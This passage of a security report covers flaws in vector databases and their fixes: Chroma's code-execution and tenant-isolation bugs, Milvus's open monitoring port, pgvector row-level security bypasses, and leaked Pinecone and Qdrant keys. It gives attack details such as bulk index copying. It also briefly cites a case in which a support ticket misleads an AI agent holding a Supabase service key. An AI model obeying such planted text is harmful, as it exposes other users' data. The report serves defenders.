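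Operators who have run the Python server can look for traces of past attacks in the cache folder where Hugging Face's software copies a model's Python files before running them. An unfamiliar model there is strong evidence of an attack, but an empty folder doesn't rule one out, since an attacker who controls the server can delete the files.

### Six months of warnings and no confirmed fix

The first report reached Chroma in November 2025, almost six months before the flaw became widely known. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* credits the report to an independent researcher called Azraelxuemo, who said Chroma never replied. Orca Security also credits Azraelxuemo with the first report.

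According to its timeline, HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma's security contact on February 17, 2026. It tried other addresses at the company a week later and an industry group for sharing security information in March. In April it tried all of these again, along with social media. It published the flaw on May 18, 90 days after its first message.

Lammerts writes that HiddenLayer made the November report and that Chroma acknowledged it on December 16. This conflicts with HiddenLayer's timeline, so Lammerts has probably combined two researchers' reports into one. It is unclear whether Chroma acknowledged the November report.

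Chroma released version 1.5.9 shortly before the flaw became public, but Lammerts tested it and found it still vulnerable. At the end of June, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) listed every release from 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected. Version 1.5.9 was still the latest in July, according to PyPI Stats, which recorded between about 290,000 and 510,000 downloads a day. Most of these downloads do not represent new servers, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many programs use Chroma without running a server.

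The evidence for the fall is less direct because it concerns the related flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), a September record of CVE-2026-45833, lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), which covers one of the tenant flaws and was last changed on October 28, lists the same version. Neither record lists a fixed version.

"Last affected" can mean that the next release is safe, or only that 1.5.9 was the newest release when someone filled in the record. Operators should therefore assume later versions are vulnerable too, unless Chroma's release notes describe a fix.

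### What the 73% figure covers

Tonglet reported that 73% of the Chroma servers HiddenLayer found through Shodan ran version 1.0.0 or later. SecurityWeek wrote that about 73% of internet-accessible installations were affected, and Orca Security that 73% ran vulnerable versions. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683 · Chromadb · Chromadb* (2026) repeats the figure as an estimate of affected installations.

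The 73% figure is based on version numbers, which the Rust and Python servers share, but only the Python server has the flaw. The official Docker images and the standard start command have used the Rust server since version 1.0.0, so many of the servers in the 73% are probably not exposed to this attack.

A vulnerable server also needs the libraries that load the models. These are optional, but Lammerts believes that most people who host Chroma themselves have installed them. If 20% of the servers with a recent version ran on Python and 80% of those had the libraries, the exploitable share would be 0.73 × 0.20 × 0.80, or about 12%. If only 5% ran on Python, it would be about 3%. Nobody has published either percentage, so the true share is unknown, but it must be below 73% if any of the recent servers run on Rust.

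The other 27% may also be vulnerable. HiddenLayer traces CVE-2026-45833 back to version 0.4.17. The attack normally requires permission to change a collection, but a server without authentication gives everyone that permission. Without a proxy, the Rust servers also let any caller read their documents, and the My Jedai leak shows that an attacker can do harm without running code.

### Conflicting reports of attacks

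Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, wrote in May that attackers were already using CVE-2026-45829. It named no victim and gave no date or source. On May 19, Lammerts noted that the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks.

OSV's June record also casts doubt on Positive Technologies' claim that the flaw has been exploited. It scores the flaw at 9.3 instead of 10.0 because it uses a rating for flaws with public attack code but no known attacks. The claim may still be right, since the code was public by then and an attack looks like a failed request in the log, but it is too vague to confirm. Operators don't need to confirm it before restricting access.

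### A valid user and someone else's data

In June 2026, HiddenLayer published four flaws in how Chroma separates tenants. Suppose a software company runs chatbots for two rival manufacturers, Brenna Pumps and Halden Pumps, on one Python-based Chroma server with authentication turned on. An employee of Halden has a valid token and a role that allows reading. The employee asks for the collection that holds Brenna's contracts:

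| What the server needs to know | What Chroma found out |
|---|---|
| Who is calling? | A Halden employee with a valid token |
| May this person read? | Yes |
| Whose data may this person read? | Chroma did not check |
| Who owns this collection? | Chroma did not check |

Chroma then returned the contracts. It had established that the employee was allowed to read, but not that the permission covered Brenna's data.

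One cause is Chroma's role-based access control (RBAC) check. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) describes how Chroma kept a list of permitted actions for each user. The check received the names of the tenant, database and collection in each request but never used them.

According to a comment in the code, the check doesn't support permissions for particular resources, so one could call this a missing feature. But the check was the only role check that came with Chroma, and the official examples used it. An operator who had given a user access to one tenant had no reason to expect that the user could read every tenant.

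HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) found that V1, the older of the two versions of Chroma's programming interface, left the tenant and database blank when it called the role check. Even a carefully written replacement for the check would therefore have had no tenant to compare with the user's. Chroma has no setting that turns V1 off.

Even if the operator replaced the role check and blocked V1 with a proxy, the Halden employee could still access Brenna's collection. The employee would name Halden as the tenant, which the new check would allow, but give the identifier of Brenna's collection. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) explains that when a request includes a collection's identifier, Chroma finds the collection by that identifier alone and ignores the tenant.

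The developers left the tenant's name out of the search on purpose. Their comment in the code explains that an identifier belongs to only one collection, so the search doesn't need the name. The identifier is enough to find the collection, but it doesn't show that the caller is allowed to open it. Security researchers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, and the chat application Chatbot UI had the same flaw with its users' files.

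These are the four flaws, each with a severity of 8.8:

| Flaw | Where the tenant check is missing | Affected since version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45830 | Collection lookup in the Python server | 0.4.17 |
| CVE-2026-45831 | Role check in the Python server | 0.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-45832 | V1 interface in the Python server | 0.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-8828 | Collection lookup in the Rust server | 1.0.0 |

To use the lookup flaws, an attacker needs the identifier of another tenant's collection. Random identifiers are impractical to guess, because the usual format has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10^36 possibilities. But the identifier appears in the URL of every request for the collection's records, so it can end up in proxy logs, error reports and monitoring tools. The role flaw may also expose it, since a user with permission to list collections could request another tenant's list.

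HiddenLayer found the same lookup flaw in the Rust server and described it in an advisory with the same title. It wrote that the flaw extends to the storage code behind Chroma Cloud, Chroma's hosted service. The advisory is based on the code and doesn't describe any attempt to read another customer's data on the live service, where a different layer might perform the missing check. On a self-hosted Rust server, the flaw matters only if the operator has added a login, because without one anyone can already read every collection.

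Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* stresses that the V1 flaw requires a valid login and does not let an attacker run code. The other three tenant flaws have the same limits. These four flaws would hardly matter if Brenna had its own server and the chatbot were the only user. But requiring a valid login gives little protection on a server that several customers share, because each customer has one.

Red Hat also says its AI products include a vulnerable Chroma package but do not run Chroma's Python server by default. One product uses Milvus or pgvector instead, and another uses Chroma only as a library. A scanner that compares package versions may still report these products as vulnerable.

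There is no sign so far that anyone has used the role flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45831 (GCVE-0-2026-45831)* (2026) includes a June 12 assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation. The flaw became public that same day, so the assessment is little evidence about the months since. The same record includes a statistical forecast from December 1 that estimates the chance of an attack within 30 days at about 0.2%.

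### Milvus offered the same functions on a second port

Port 9091 in Milvus is for health checks and metrics, such as memory use and queries per second. Until February 2026, it also gave access to functions for managing collections, data and users. OSV lists this access as one cause of CVE-2026-26190. Milvus's developers had connected the same functions to two web servers, and only the server on the main port checked credentials.

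Suppose Brenna's administrator had turned on authentication, changed the root password and allowed only the chatbot's machine to reach port 19530. The monitoring system would still have needed port 9091 to collect metrics. Anyone who could use that system's network connection could have read or deleted the contracts through port 9091 without a password.

An intruder could also have used port 9091 to create a user or change an existing user's password. A new account would keep working on the main port after the operator installed the fix, so after updating, operators whose port 9091 was exposed should look for unfamiliar users and change all passwords.

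The port also had a debugging function that could evaluate expressions inside the running program. It required a token, but the default was the name of the folder where Milvus keeps its records in etcd, a separate configuration database. This name is the same in every default installation, so the token gave almost no protection.

An attacker could use the debugging function to read the scrambled passwords of Milvus users, shut down the component that receives requests, and write files to the server, which might let the attacker run code. The function also revealed the key to MinIO, the storage system that holds Milvus's data files. An attacker who could reach MinIO could use this key to copy the files directly, without leaving any queries in Milvus's logs.

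The fixed versions are 2.5.27 and 2.6.10. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected and gives no fix for the 2.4 series, so operators still using it have to move to a newer one. Those who can't update should block outside access to port 9091. Changing the folder name makes the token harder to guess but doesn't protect the data functions. On a database already in use, the change can also cut Milvus off from its existing records.

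The developers received two separate reports of the flaw, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find. OSV also reports that a "significant number" of Milvus servers are visible on the internet, but gives no count.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-64513, affected the Milvus proxy, the component that checks credentials on the main port. The proxy skipped this check for requests that carried a header (a line of information sent with a request) marking them as coming from another part of Milvus. Outside callers could add the same header, so anyone who could reach the proxy could act as an administrator.

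Milvus's developers fixed this in November 2025, in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5. They advised operators who couldn't update at once to use a gateway to remove the sourceID header from all incoming requests. Version 2.6.5 still had the open functions on port 9091, so operators who updated to it in November remained vulnerable through that port until the February release.

### What configuration could have prevented

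An operator could have blocked some of these attacks with the right settings, but usually not with the ones that the products themselves offered for authentication:

| Flaw | What would have helped | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45829, a stranger runs code on Chroma | The Rust server, or a reverse proxy that checks credentials | The Python server's own passwords and tokens |
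| CVE-2026-45833, a user runs code on Chroma | Giving fewer users permission to change collections | Requiring a login |
| Chroma's four tenant flaws | A separate server for each tenant | A role meant for only one tenant |
| CVE-2026-26190, open functions on Milvus's port 9091 | A firewall rule for that port | Authentication and a strong root password |
| CVE-2025-64513, a bypass of Milvus's proxy | A gateway that removes the internal header | Authentication and a strong root password |

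Even before the flaws were known, a careful operator would have closed port 9091 to everything except the monitoring system, since normally nothing else needs it. Removing a specific header became an obvious step only after the developers described the problem. Until then, an operator could only have limited which machines could reach the proxy.

Sending a request without credentials is a good test for Weaviate, but it would have made vulnerable Chroma and Milvus servers look secure. Chroma's Python server refused such a request in Lammerts's test, and a Milvus server with CVE-2026-26190 would have refused it on the main port. The operator would have needed to repeat the test on every port the server listened on. To find the tenant flaws, the operator could have created two test tenants and tried to read one's data with the other's login, through both versions of Chroma's interface.

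No test of this kind would have found CVE-2026-45829, because the server did eventually reject the request. An operator watching the server's outgoing traffic might have noticed it connecting to Hugging Face. Otherwise, finding the flaw required reading the code. Fixing it requires a code change.

Configuration can still limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet. If Brenna's application computes all the vectors itself, the database server doesn't need a key for an embedding service or a connection to Hugging Face. An attacker who ran code on that server could steal the documents stored there, but would find fewer keys to other systems. Putting Brenna and Halden on separate servers would also keep an attacker who broke into one server from reading the files on the other. Separate servers cost little for two customers, but a company with thousands may be unable to afford them and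 have to rely on the database's own tenant checks.

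## pgvector: access rules inherited from PostgreSQL

pgvector adds a vector data type, distance calculations and vector indexes to PostgreSQL, but it has no server, port or user accounts of its own. A collection is an ordinary PostgreSQL table with a column for vectors, and PostgreSQL handles logins, permissions, encryption and logging. PostgreSQL can also limit each caller to certain rows, which makes it possible for rival customers to share one table. However, this protection is off until someone sets it up, and several common ways of building an application bypass it.

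### What PostgreSQL provides by default

A new PostgreSQL server normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To allow connections from other machines, the operator has to change the address the server listens on and add a rule stating which users may connect, from where, and how they must log in. The official Docker image listens on all network interfaces, but it won't start until the operator sets a password or explicitly chooses to do without one. A new Qdrant or Chroma server accepts requests from anyone who can reach it.

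PostgreSQL also has permissions for single tables and columns. Brenna Pumps could let its chatbot read each passage and title but not the customer number, so a careless developer couldn't send that number to users' browsers. It couldn't withhold the vectors this way, because a similarity search sorts by the vector column, and PostgreSQL only lets callers sort by columns they have permission to read.

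Operators who install PostgreSQL themselves often have to set up encrypted connections. The server also doesn't log ordinary queries by default, so a thief who read a whole table would leave little trace.

The largest gap is that, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, tables have no policies by default, so anyone with permission to read a table can read every row. To restrict this, the operator enables row-level security for the table and writes a policy, which is a condition that a row must meet before a caller can see it. If the operator enables row-level security but forgets to write a policy, ordinary callers see no rows, which breaks the application but exposes no data.

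### A search with and without a policy

Suppose the software company that runs chatbots for Brenna and its rival Halden Pumps keeps both firms' passages in one pgvector table. A Halden salesperson asks what discount to offer a dairy, and the application requests the two closest passages from these four:

| Row | Tenant | Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brenna | Calder Dairy gets 12% off its 2027 service contract. | 0.96 |
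| 2 | Halden | Dairies get 5% off if they sign for three years. | 0.94 |
| 3 | Brenna | The seal at Calder Dairy failed in March. | 0.71 |
| 4 | Halden | The sales director must approve discounts above 10%. | 0.60 |

Without a policy, the database returns rows 1 and 2, and the chatbot may tell Halden what its rival charges. With a policy that allows only rows whose tenant matches the caller's, the database returns rows 2 and 4. PostgreSQL applies the condition to every query on the table, so an attempt to read the whole table as Halden would also return only Halden's passages.

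The application has to identify the tenant to PostgreSQL. The company can give each tenant a separate database role, or use one shared role and have the application record the tenant in a setting before each search. A shared role is easier with thousands of tenants, but applications usually reuse database connections, so if the setting is left in place, the next person's search may run as the previous tenant. Developers can avoid this by making the setting expire at the end of each transaction. A shared role also requires that users can't run their own SQL (PostgreSQL's query language), because they could use it to change the setting.

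### Three ways to undo the policy

The same search gives different results depending on how the application runs it:

| How the application searches | Rows returned | Does Halden get Brenna's discount? |
|---|---|---|
| With a role that the policy covers | 2 and 4 | No |
| As the table's owner | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| With a service key exempt from policies | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Through a function that runs with the owner's rights | 1 and 2 | Yes |

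Developers often use one login to create the tables and run the application, so the application connects as the tables' owner. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, owners normally bypass row-level security unless they turn on the FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY option. That option has no effect on superusers or on roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute. The official Docker image creates a superuser account, so an application that uses it bypasses every row-level policy. An owner can also turn row-level security off, and so can anyone who steals the owner's password. Applications can avoid these problems by using a separate login that owns no tables and has neither superuser status nor BYPASSRLS.

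The service key comes from Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases and lets websites query them directly from visitors' browsers. Each project has a public key for browsers and a secret one, called service_role, for administrative work on the developer's server. Willison points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the secret key bypasses all row-level security, and describes how a support ticket could mislead an AI agent that used it. If the chatbot's server uses this key for ordinary searches, the database no longer separates the tenants, and only the application's filter keeps Halden from reading Brenna's contracts.

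The last bypass involves functions, which are named queries stored in the database. Developers often put a similarity search in a function so that a web application can call it. A PostgreSQL function normally runs with the caller's rights, but its creator can mark it "security definer", which makes it run with its owner's rights. If the owner is exempt from the policy, so is every search through the function. Views can cause the same problem. They are stored queries that callers can read like tables, and they use their owner's rights by default.

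Such functions can also be used to restrict callers to searching, which neither Weaviate's nor Qdrant's permissions can do. The company could let callers run the search function but not read the table, and have the function return at most ten passages. To keep the tenants apart, the function's owner should be a role that the policy covers, and the policy should check the tenant setting rather than the name of the current role, because inside the function that is the owner's name for every caller.

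A function also needs to check that the caller is allowed to use any identifier they supply. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56235* (2026) describes functions in Capgo, a service for updating mobile apps, that anyone could call with the public Supabase key. A caller who supplied another organization's identifier received its usage figures, because the functions didn't check whether the caller was a member. They returned an empty list if the organization didn't exist, so outsiders could also find out which organizations existed. A search function with the same omission would return another organization's passages.

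### Why a policy can leave too few results

Comparing a question with every stored vector gives exact results but is slow in a large table. Many pgvector users therefore add an HNSW index, which links each vector to some of its nearest neighbors. A search follows these links toward the question and collects a limited number of candidates, 40 by default. The results are approximate because the search can miss a close vector that its path doesn't reach.

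The index holds vectors but not the tenant column. According to Crunchy Data's *Hybrid Search Patterns with Postgres and pgvector*, PostgreSQL can check other conditions only after the index has returned its candidates. In an AWS example, a filter that matches 10% of the data leaves about four of the 40 candidates, no matter how many suitable rows the table contains. That example is about shoppers filtering clothes, but a policy has the same effect because PostgreSQL runs it as part of the query.

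Four is only an average. If a tenant's rows are spread evenly among the candidates, the chance that a search finds nothing is (1 − p)^40, where p is the tenant's share of the table. An application that wants ten passages would get these results:

| Tenant's share of the table | Average number of results | Chance of at least ten | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | Over 99.9% | Almost zero |
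| 10% | 4 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.4 | Almost zero | 67% |

The candidates are rarely split evenly between the two firms. Halden's questions will often be closest to its own documents, which helps. But both firms sell pumps, so if Brenna has ten times as many passages, a general question about seals may produce 40 candidates, nearly all of them Brenna's.

The shortage also reveals a little about other tenants' data. A Halden user who gets one result but knows the firm has dozens of passages on the subject can infer that other tenants have many passages closer to the question. A chatbot usually hides the number of results, but a user whose program calls the database directly can see it.

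Developers may conclude that the policy is broken, because the chatbot keeps answering that it has no information while the same search with the service key, which bypasses the policy, returns ten passages instead of four. The other six belong to other tenants. If the application filters them out, the same four remain, so bypassing the policy adds results only if the application shows people data they shouldn't see.

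Since version 0.8.0, pgvector has offered a better solution called iterative scans. If too few candidates pass the filter, the search keeps going back to the index for more until it has enough results or reaches a limit. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans*, a copy of pgvector's documentation, describes a strict mode that returns results in exact order of distance and a relaxed mode that finds more of the correct results but may return some slightly out of order. Operators have to enable either mode themselves.

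An HNSW index scan is limited to 20,000 rows by default. With rows spread evenly, finding ten results for a tenant with 1% of the table takes about 1,000 rows, well within the limit. For a tenant with 0.01%, it would take about 100,000, so an exact search is better. PostgreSQL can use an ordinary index on the tenant column to find the tenant's rows, then compare the question with each of them. In a table of a million passages, that means only 100 comparisons. PostgreSQL's *pgvector 0.8.0 released* recommends avoiding approximate indexes where an exact search is just as fast, and version 0.8.0 improved how PostgreSQL chooses between them. Giving a large tenant its own partition and index also works, since every candidate then belongs to that tenant.

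### Open tables on hosted PostgreSQL

Scans of hosted PostgreSQL have found thousands of databases with missing or ineffective row-level security. The scans covered PostgreSQL tables in general and did not count how many held vectors, but they are relevant because PostgreSQL applies the same access rules to a table of passages as to a table of users.

Most of the evidence concerns Supabase, where the website's code intentionally gives every visitor the public key. Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a security scanner, explains that this design is safe only if row-level security is set up correctly. If a table that the public key can reach lacks row-level security, any visitor can read all its rows and may be able to change them.

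The first widely discussed case involved Lovable, a service that uses AI to build websites from written instructions and often stores their data in Supabase. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes insufficient row-level security in sites Lovable generated up to April 15, 2025, and lists a severity of 9.3. Strangers could read from and write to the sites' tables. Lovable disputes the CVE because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Because Lovable is a hosted service, customers had no corrected version to install and needed to check the rules in their own databases.

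The problem is usually said to affect 170 of 1,645 applications, or 10.3%. This figure appears in several social media posts collected alongside Intruder's record, but not in the record itself. The posts describe a researcher's March 2025 scan of applications from Lovable's public showcase. The showcase is not a random sample, so the share among all Lovable sites could have been higher or lower.

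UpGuard published a much larger survey, *Everything Everywhere*, on September 23, 2026. It started with about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read. Antipov (2026) describes the method in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*. The researchers took the project's address and public key from each site's code and checked whether they could read a table called "users". If there was no such table, the server sometimes suggested the name of another.

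The 16,326 databases amount to about 5% of the domains. The share of Supabase databases that are open is probably different, because several domains can use the same database, and a database with a closed users table may have other tables that are open. The test could easily have missed a table of passages with a name like "documents".

*Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by the security vendor Abbi Labs, reports that 9,104 of the databases (56%) held personal data. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, also writes that more than half did. But Antipov explains that UpGuard judged this mostly from table and field names and did not download all the contents. An "email" column, for example, could be empty or full of test entries.

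UpGuard examined a few databases more closely and confirmed that the data in them was real. A service for creators of adult content exposed records of 65,467 users, including details from identity documents, and more than 100,000 private messages. A company that helps people move to Canada stored 884 clients' passwords in plain text. A service that receives one-time codes exposed over 100,000 text messages, some ordinary conversations between strangers. UpGuard notified the owners of applications where it had confirmed a serious exposure.

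In a newer count for Lovable, published in November 2026, the German security company Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). Of these, 24,664 sent visitors database records without a login. Many sites do this on purpose, for example to display products. Of the sites that sent records, 7,403 (30%) included email addresses. TrustList's *Study finds 24,664 Lovable-built sites hand out database rows* repeats the company's warning that this 30% is not a confirmed leak rate, since some addresses may be public business contacts. For the same reason, comparing it with the 10.3% from 2025 wouldn't show whether the problem had grown.

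Supabase now turns on row-level security for tables that people create in its dashboard, but tables created by scripts, outside tools or AI agents may not have it. AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*. A more far-reaching change makes new tables unavailable through the web interface that browsers use unless the developer grants access. Supabase began to phase in this change for new projects on May 30, 2026, and extended it to existing projects on October 30. Older tables keep the access they had, so the change doesn't close any of the databases that UpGuard found.

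Supabase also used to let anyone with a project's public key list all its tables and columns, but it says its newer public keys no longer allow this. This makes tables with unusual names harder to find, but common names such as "users" are still easy to guess. Operators can also limit direct PostgreSQL connections to certain IP addresses. This doesn't protect tables exposed through the web interface, because visitors' browsers need to reach that interface from anywhere.

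### CVE-2026-3172: a flaw in building the index

A flaw in pgvector's own code could expose table data even when access policies were correct. NVD's *CVE-2026-3172 Detail* describes a buffer overflow in versions 0.6.0 to 0.8.1, in which the program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. The flaw let a database user read sensitive data from other tables or crash the server. PostgreSQL checks permissions and policies when it runs a query, but these checks don't apply to data that a faulty program exposes from the server's memory.

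The overflow occurred while pgvector built an HNSW index. PostgreSQL can speed up this work on a large table by dividing it among processes that share memory. According to *CVE-2026-3172* (2026), an assessment by EDB, which sells PostgreSQL products, an attack required a database login and an index build that used more than one of these processes.

With the shared table, someone who could only ask Halden's chatbot questions would not normally have been able to exploit the flaw, because PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner create an index on it. An attacker who controlled an application that connected as the owner could have created one, and so could a customer with a login and permission to create tables. Such access is common on servers that several development teams share. An administrator could set the number of additional processes to zero, but this prevents accidents more reliably than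 attacks because any user can change the setting back for their own session.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3172* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.1. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3172* (2026) includes a CISA assessment from February 26 that recorded no exploitation, but the flaw had become public only the day before.

Version 0.8.2 fixes the flaw, but operators who rely on a hosting provider or a Linux distribution may not receive it immediately. *pgvector 0.8.2 and the trouble with parallel HNSW* warns that many hosting providers install new pgvector versions weeks after release. Debian's *CVE-2026-3172* lists the package in its "trixie" release as vulnerable, and in early March 2026 Ubuntu had not yet evaluated the packages in two of its releases. Operators who have installed every available PostgreSQL update therefore still need to check their pgvector version.

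## Pinecone and Qdrant Cloud: stolen keys in hosted services

Hosted vector databases require a key from the first request, so a customer can't leave one open by forgetting to turn on authentication. An outsider has to steal a key or break into the company that runs the service. In 2024, researchers found Pinecone keys in poorly protected AI applications. In late November 2026, an intruder gained administrative access to part of Qdrant Cloud.

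A hosted service has a data plane, which stores records and answers queries, and a control plane, which creates and manages the databases. A customer's key normally works only for that customer's databases, but an intruder in the control plane may be able to reach many customers' databases.

### What a Pinecone key can do

Pinecone keeps records in indexes, its name for collections, and groups the indexes into projects. Each key belongs to one project. Pinecone's *Security overview* describes six roles for keys:

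| Role | What a key with this role can do |
|---|---|
| ProjectEditor | Read and write everything in the project |
| ProjectViewer | Read everything in the project |
| ControlPlaneEditor | Create, configure and delete indexes and backups |
| ControlPlaneViewer | List and describe indexes and backups |
| DataPlaneEditor | Search, fetch, add, change and delete records |
| DataPlaneViewer | Search and fetch records, and list their identifiers |

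If a customer creates a key through Pinecone's API without choosing a role, the key gets the ProjectEditor role, according to Pinecone's *Create an API key* (2026). This default is much safer than a server with no authentication, but it gives a chatbot far more access than it needs.

None of the roles limits a key to one index. Suppose Brenna Pumps keeps its contracts, manuals and personnel files in three indexes of the same project. The sales chatbot needs only the contracts, but anyone who copied its key could also read the personnel files. If the key had the default role, that person could also delete all three indexes. To separate the data, the firm would have to put each index in its own project with its own key. Adding a narrower role to an existing key would not help, because a key has the combined permissions of all its roles, according to Pinecone's *Manage roles and access*.

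A Pinecone key can't manage a project's members or its other keys, so a thief can't use a stolen key to create another. Deleting the stolen key ends the thief's access, although they may already have copied the data. By contrast, anyone who steals Qdrant's administrator key can use it to sign new tokens.

### Copying a whole index

As with Weaviate and Qdrant, a read-only key is enough to copy everything. A caller with the DataPlaneViewer role can page through the identifiers of all the records in a namespace, a named section of an index. Pinecone's *List record IDs* (2026) gives a limit of 100 identifiers per request. The caller can then fetch the records with their vectors and metadata, as Pinecone's *Fetch records* (2026) describes, using up to 1,000 identifiers per request.

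At those limits, copying Brenna's 40,000 passages would take 400 requests for the identifiers and 40 for the records. A million records would take 11,000 requests, or about 18 minutes at ten requests a second.

A thief who wants only part of an index can fetch it directly by filtering on metadata. Pinecone's *Fetch records by metadata* (2026) describes a function that returns the records matching a filter, such as Calder Dairy's customer number. Pinecone's newer document indexes, which also support text search, let the caller supply a filter and page through all the matches (Pinecone, 2026).

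The identifiers alone can be revealing. In Pinecone's examples, each is a document's name followed by a code for the passage. If Brenna used file names in the same way, anyone who listed the identifiers would learn much of what the table of ten records showed, even if the firm had removed every metadata field.

Listing identifiers works only on serverless indexes, the current standard type. To copy an older, pod-based index, a thief would need to already know the identifiers or collect records through repeated searches. However, Pinecone notes that pod-based indexes don't support role-based access control and always let project members read and write the data.

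A key with only data plane rights can't list the project's indexes, so its holder also needs an index's address. This is a weak obstacle because applications often store the key and the address together.

### Private connections and audit logs

A customer can connect to Pinecone through a private endpoint, which keeps traffic from its own cloud network off the public internet. The database can still be reached from the internet until the customer turns on a separate setting that blocks it, and Pinecone tells customers to leave that setting off until the private connection works. If a customer then forgets to turn it on, a stolen key still works from anywhere.

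With the setting on, Pinecone rejects data requests that arrive over the internet, even with a valid key. This is strong protection against a leaked key, but the setting applies to the whole project, so an analyst's script that connects from home would stop working. It also covers only the data plane. Control plane requests still travel over the public internet, so a thief with a ProjectEditor key could probably still delete an index, even though they couldn't read it.

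Pinecone's audit logs would not show that someone had copied an index. They record events such as logins, new keys, deleted indexes and new backups, but the list of recorded events doesn't include searching, listing or fetching records. Pinecone offers the logs only on its Enterprise plan or with an add-on for health data, and logging starts only after the customer turns it on.

The customer could watch usage instead. Pinecone measures reads in billable units, and in November 2026 it introduced an export that breaks down costs by project and index, according to Releasebot's *Pinecone Release Notes* (2026). Copying a whole index might stand out in that export if the index normally receives a few hundred queries a day, but probably not if it is busy. This export, too, is only for Enterprise customers. A more reliable method is to send all requests through the customer's own server and log them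 there, but that log won't include requests that a thief sends directly to Pinecone with the stolen key.

### How applications gave keys away

Pinecone returns a key's secret value only once, when the customer creates the key. The customer has to save a copy, and the application needs one to connect. The key's security then depends on the least secure program or file that holds a copy.

In 2024, Legit Security found 959 servers on the internet running Flowise, one of those programs. Most required a password, but early versions of Flowise checked it only if the address in a request was in lower-case letters, so anyone could skip the check by writing the address in capitals. This flaw, CVE-2024-31621, affected 438 of the 959 servers. Some older versions also stored passwords and keys as plain text, so a visitor who bypassed the login could read them.

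The researchers collected only a couple of dozen secrets, including keys for OpenAI, GitHub and Pinecone, so most of the 438 servers can't have yielded any. They did not report how many were Pinecone keys. Someone had typed one Pinecone key directly into a field in a chatbot's configuration. The key's owner could have lost control of the data even if Pinecone itself was configured correctly.

A similar flaw in AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with one's own documents, became public on January 27, 2026. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24477* (2026), versions before 1.10.0 could reveal the key for a Qdrant database to visitors who had not logged in. A function that reported whether setup was complete included the key in plain text in its response. Anyone with the key could read and change the whole database.

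The flaw affected only people who had followed the advice to protect Qdrant with a key. If they had also blocked outside connections to the database, a stranger on the internet couldn't use the leaked key. A hosted database that accepts connections from any address lacks this second barrier. Version 1.10.0 stops AnythingLLM from showing the key, but a key that was already exposed still works, so operators also need to replace it after updating.

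Pinecone's Java library has also leaked keys. It accepted keys with stray characters, such as a line break at the end of a file, and then wrote the full key into error messages and logs. Version 6.3.1 fixed this in November 2026. Logs often go to a separate monitoring service that more people can read, so Pinecone advised affected customers to search their logs for the key and replace the key.

Two days earlier, version 6.3.0 had fixed a different problem, in which two parts of the same program that used different keys could share one connection to an index. A company that served Brenna and Halden Pumps from one program, with a separate key for each, might therefore not have had the separation it expected.

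### Keys in public code

Developers also accidentally publish keys in their code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million were for AI services, an increase of 81%. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets.

These totals don't show how many keys for vector databases leaked. A GitGuardian blog post breaks the AI figures down by service but doesn't count Pinecone or Qdrant separately. GitGuardian does report that leaks from a group of services including vector storage grew five times as fast as leaks from the main model providers. But its examples from this group are two web search services and a tool for building chatbots, so the figure is weak evidence about vector databases.

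The growth rates also need caution. The report has leaked keys for Brave Search up 1,255%, while the blog post has them up 135%.

The evidence is better for databases that may use pgvector. GitGuardian found over 248,600 leaked Supabase secrets in 2025, more than ten times as many as in 2024. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. About 14% of these, or roughly 3,400, were PostgreSQL connection strings, which usually contain a database's address, user name and password. Nobody knows how many of these databases held vectors.

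Leaked secrets often keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. A developer who notices a key in public code may only delete the line, which leaves the key in the earlier versions of the file that GitHub keeps and in any copies people have made. Revoking the key makes all of these copies useless.

Finding every legitimate copy of a key can be harder than revoking it. GitGuardian examined data that malware had collected from 6,943 computers and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. If an operator replaces a key without updating every program that uses it, the programs that were missed stop working, which gives busy teams a reason to postpone the change.

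New Pinecone keys start with a fixed prefix, so scanning software can easily recognize them. This helps customers find keys in their files before they publish the files, but it also helps thieves, so customers should assume that someone will quickly find any key they publish.

### The break-in at Qdrant Cloud

According to *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026), the intruder at Qdrant Cloud used stolen credentials that Qdrant's own software relied on to automate internal operations, and so did not need any customer's key. This is the fullest account of the intrusion, and it draws on the notice that Qdrant sent to its customers.

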